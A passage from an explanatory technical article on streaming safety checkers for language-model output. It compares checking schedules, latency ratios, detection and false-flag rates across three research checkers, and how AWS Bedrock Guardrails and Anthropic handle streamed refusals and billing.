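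| Schedule | First visible text | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end, text held until then | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Each sentence, generation paused | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Each sentence, in parallel | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

The parallel schedule finishes as early as running a single check at the end, and it shows its first text three seconds sooner. Only the last check adds to the total time, because the model writes the next sentence while each earlier check runs.

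The earlier checks add delay only when a check takes longer than writing the next sentence. With 10-token sentences and 36-millisecond checks, this happens above about 278 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, each of the 15 earlier checks adds 4.75 milliseconds, and the formula gives a total overhead of about 107 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues give 102.5, which is the formula's result for 14 earlier checks. Both figures are far below the 576 milliseconds that pausing would add. At 50 tokens per second, a check could take up to 200 milliseconds without delaying the next one, so checks could run much slower on a busy server without adding to the overhead from earlier checks.

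These totals are estimates from replayed answers, not timings of a live service, and they exclude the checker's computation. If the checker rereads the answer from the beginning each time, 16 checks process 1,360 answer tokens, compared with 160 for a single check at the end. Storing the checker's keys and values would avoid most of this repetition, but the operator would still have to run a second model on every answer, including the harmless ones.

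Stopping unsafe answers early saved between 64 and 451 tokens per answer, on average, in Yu and colleagues' five test sets. The saving is small in ordinary traffic. Even if 0.5% of answers were unsafe and each stop saved 451 tokens, the average saving would be only about 2 tokens per request.

The checker flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences. Yu and colleagues count from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins, so some flags may be predictions based on the request or a compliant opening. Much of this early detection came from training on unfinished answers. On one test set, WildGuardTest, a version trained only on complete answers flagged 61.3% within two sentences, compared with 88.7% for the full method.

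The checker also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, and 15.2% on its worst test set. Many of these answers respond to harmful or suspicious requests, so the rate in ordinary traffic may be lower. Frequent checks make false flags more likely. If an answer has a 7.41% chance of a false flag over 16 independent checks, the chance per check is about 0.5%. With 160 checks at that rate, more than half of all safe answers would be wrongly flagged at least once. The real increase would be smaller because successive checks cover nearly the same text, but a checker that runs on every token still needs a much lower error rate per check.

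Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't withdraw sentences it has already released. If the fifth sentence shows that the first four were part of a harmful plan, the user still has those four. A self-correcting model can still withdraw them if the client supports it.

### Checking every token

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built checkers that estimate after each token how harmful the likely continuations are, so "To build a bomb, first you must" can get a high score before any instructions appear. To train the checkers, the researchers had four language models continue unfinished answers, scored the results with a safety model and used the average score as the target.

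Whether such a checker can keep up depends on this ratio:

ρ = time per check ÷ time per generated token

If ρ is below 1, the decision about a token arrives before the next one is ready to show. Kavumba and colleagues timed seven checkers on H100 chips, alongside Llama models that took 9.8 milliseconds per token (8 billion parameters) and 99.2 milliseconds (70 billion, on two chips). Across the seven, ρ was 0.243 to 0.969 with the smaller Llama model and 0.024 to 0.096 with the larger one. Four of the checkers are:

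| Checker | Time per check | ρ, 8B model | ρ, 70B model | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

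Larger checkers did not stop unsafe answers any sooner, but they flagged fewer safe ones. The last column uses safe answers that share vocabulary with unsafe requests, so it is a stress test, not an estimate for normal traffic.

A ratio below 1 means that checking causes no delay, but the checker still needs hardware. At 0.969, the checker runs for almost as long as the model it checks, so the operator may need nearly twice as many chips. The ratio is also an average, and a slight slowdown of the checker would push it above 1.

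For ratios above 1, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of extra tokens that reach the user before a stop as ρ rounded up to a whole number, minus 1. This assumes that the checker starts on each token immediately. If it has to check every token one after another, it falls further behind as the answer grows. At ρ = 1.25, it has checked only 240 tokens when the model finishes the 300th. The operator can then check only every second token, or hold text until it has been checked, which slows the answer to the checker's speed.

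"On time" in the table means before the end of the sentence in which the harm begins, so the user may already have seen most of that sentence. In 91% of the 813 unsafe answers tested, the harm begins in the first sentence, so the test gives little information about harm that appears late in a long answer. The checkers stopped an answer only after two unsafe judgements in a row, which reduces false stops but lets at least one more token through unless the server holds it back.

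### Waiting for several harmful tokens

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker, the Streaming Content Monitor, that gives operators direct control over this compromise. It labels each token as harmful or harmless, and the server stops the answer after *k* harmful tokens, which don't have to be consecutive. Raising *k* reduces false stops but exposes more text before the server stops.

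As *k* increased, the share of justified stops rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%. About 44% of the answers in Li and colleagues' dataset are harmful, so these figures imply that the share of harmless answers stopped by mistake fell from about 15% to 1.5%. If only 0.5% of answers were harmful, about 3% of stops would be justified at the lowest *k* and 24% at the highest. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would therefore probably choose a larger *k* than one whose traffic resembled the dataset.

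With *k* = 4, the largest version of the monitor caught 97.2% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. In the dataset, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in harmful answers are labelled harmful, so roughly seven in ten words within a harmful sentence have that label. Waiting for ten labelled words instead of one would therefore let through only about 13 more words, and a buffer of 20 tokens or so would hide most of them.

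The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped them after 18% of their tokens. The harmful answers average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, which is more than a 75-token buffer could hide. Some of those words would be harmless introduction, but the user would still see the beginning of an unsafe answer.

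Li and colleagues report percentages that depend on the length of the answer, Yu and colleagues count sentences from its start, and Kavumba and colleagues measure from the sentence where the harm begins, so a reader can't use these figures to rank the three checkers. To choose one, an operator would need to run all three on the same answers and count how many harmful tokens each lets through and how many harmless answers it stops.

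### What AWS and Anthropic document

Commercial services offer similar choices. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), a draft dated January 10, describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. The default, synchronous mode holds one or more pieces of the answer until it has checked them, which AWS considers more accurate but slower. Developers can choose the asynchronous mode with a setting described in AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026), dated January 6. With asynchronous filtering in general, text can reach the user before it has been fully checked, so the client needs a way to remove it.

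Bedrock's agents check every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (January 13, 2026). At about four characters per token, that is a check every 12 or 13 tokens, or 24 checks for a 300-token answer. A larger interval means fewer checks and larger pieces of text. Kong's gateway, which sits between applications and models, measures the interval in tokens. Its documentation, *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, uses 50 tokens as an example, which take one second to generate at 50 tokens per second. By default, Kong's policy checks only the user's input, so an operator who wants to filter answers has to turn that on.

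Anthropic runs classifiers on the text its Claude models stream. According to the March 2026 version of its *Handle streaming refusals*, a stream from Claude 4 or a later model ends with the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier intervenes. An example in the June version still contains the partial text "Hello..", so the client has to decide whether to remove what it has already shown. Anthropic also explains, in a page from the same month, that a refusal arrives with the status code for a successful request, so a client that checks only for error codes would treat the fragment as a complete answer.

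The client also has to reset the conversation. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that continuing without a reset will lead to further refusals. For some models, the client or Anthropic's server can send the refused request to a different model, which is similar to a full restart. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, from June 2026, distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself. Both have the same stop reason, but an additional field identifies the classifier. Anyone measuring over-refusal should record that field, because a classifier's block is not evidence of how the model was trained.

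Anthropic stated in September 2025, and again in May 2026, that it bills customers for the output tokens in a partial answer up to the refusal. If the client retries the blocked request on another model, a credit from Anthropic can reduce the price of the prompt to the rate for text the server has already processed.

The rule covers answers that end in a refusal, but not text that a model withdraws and replaces within the same answer. If a provider billed withdrawn text in the same way, the customer in the earlier 500-token example would pay for 921 output tokens with a full restart (84% more) and 522 with a rewind by count (4% more). A customer can look for such charges by subtracting any hidden reasoning tokens from the billed output tokens and comparing the result with the length of the answer.
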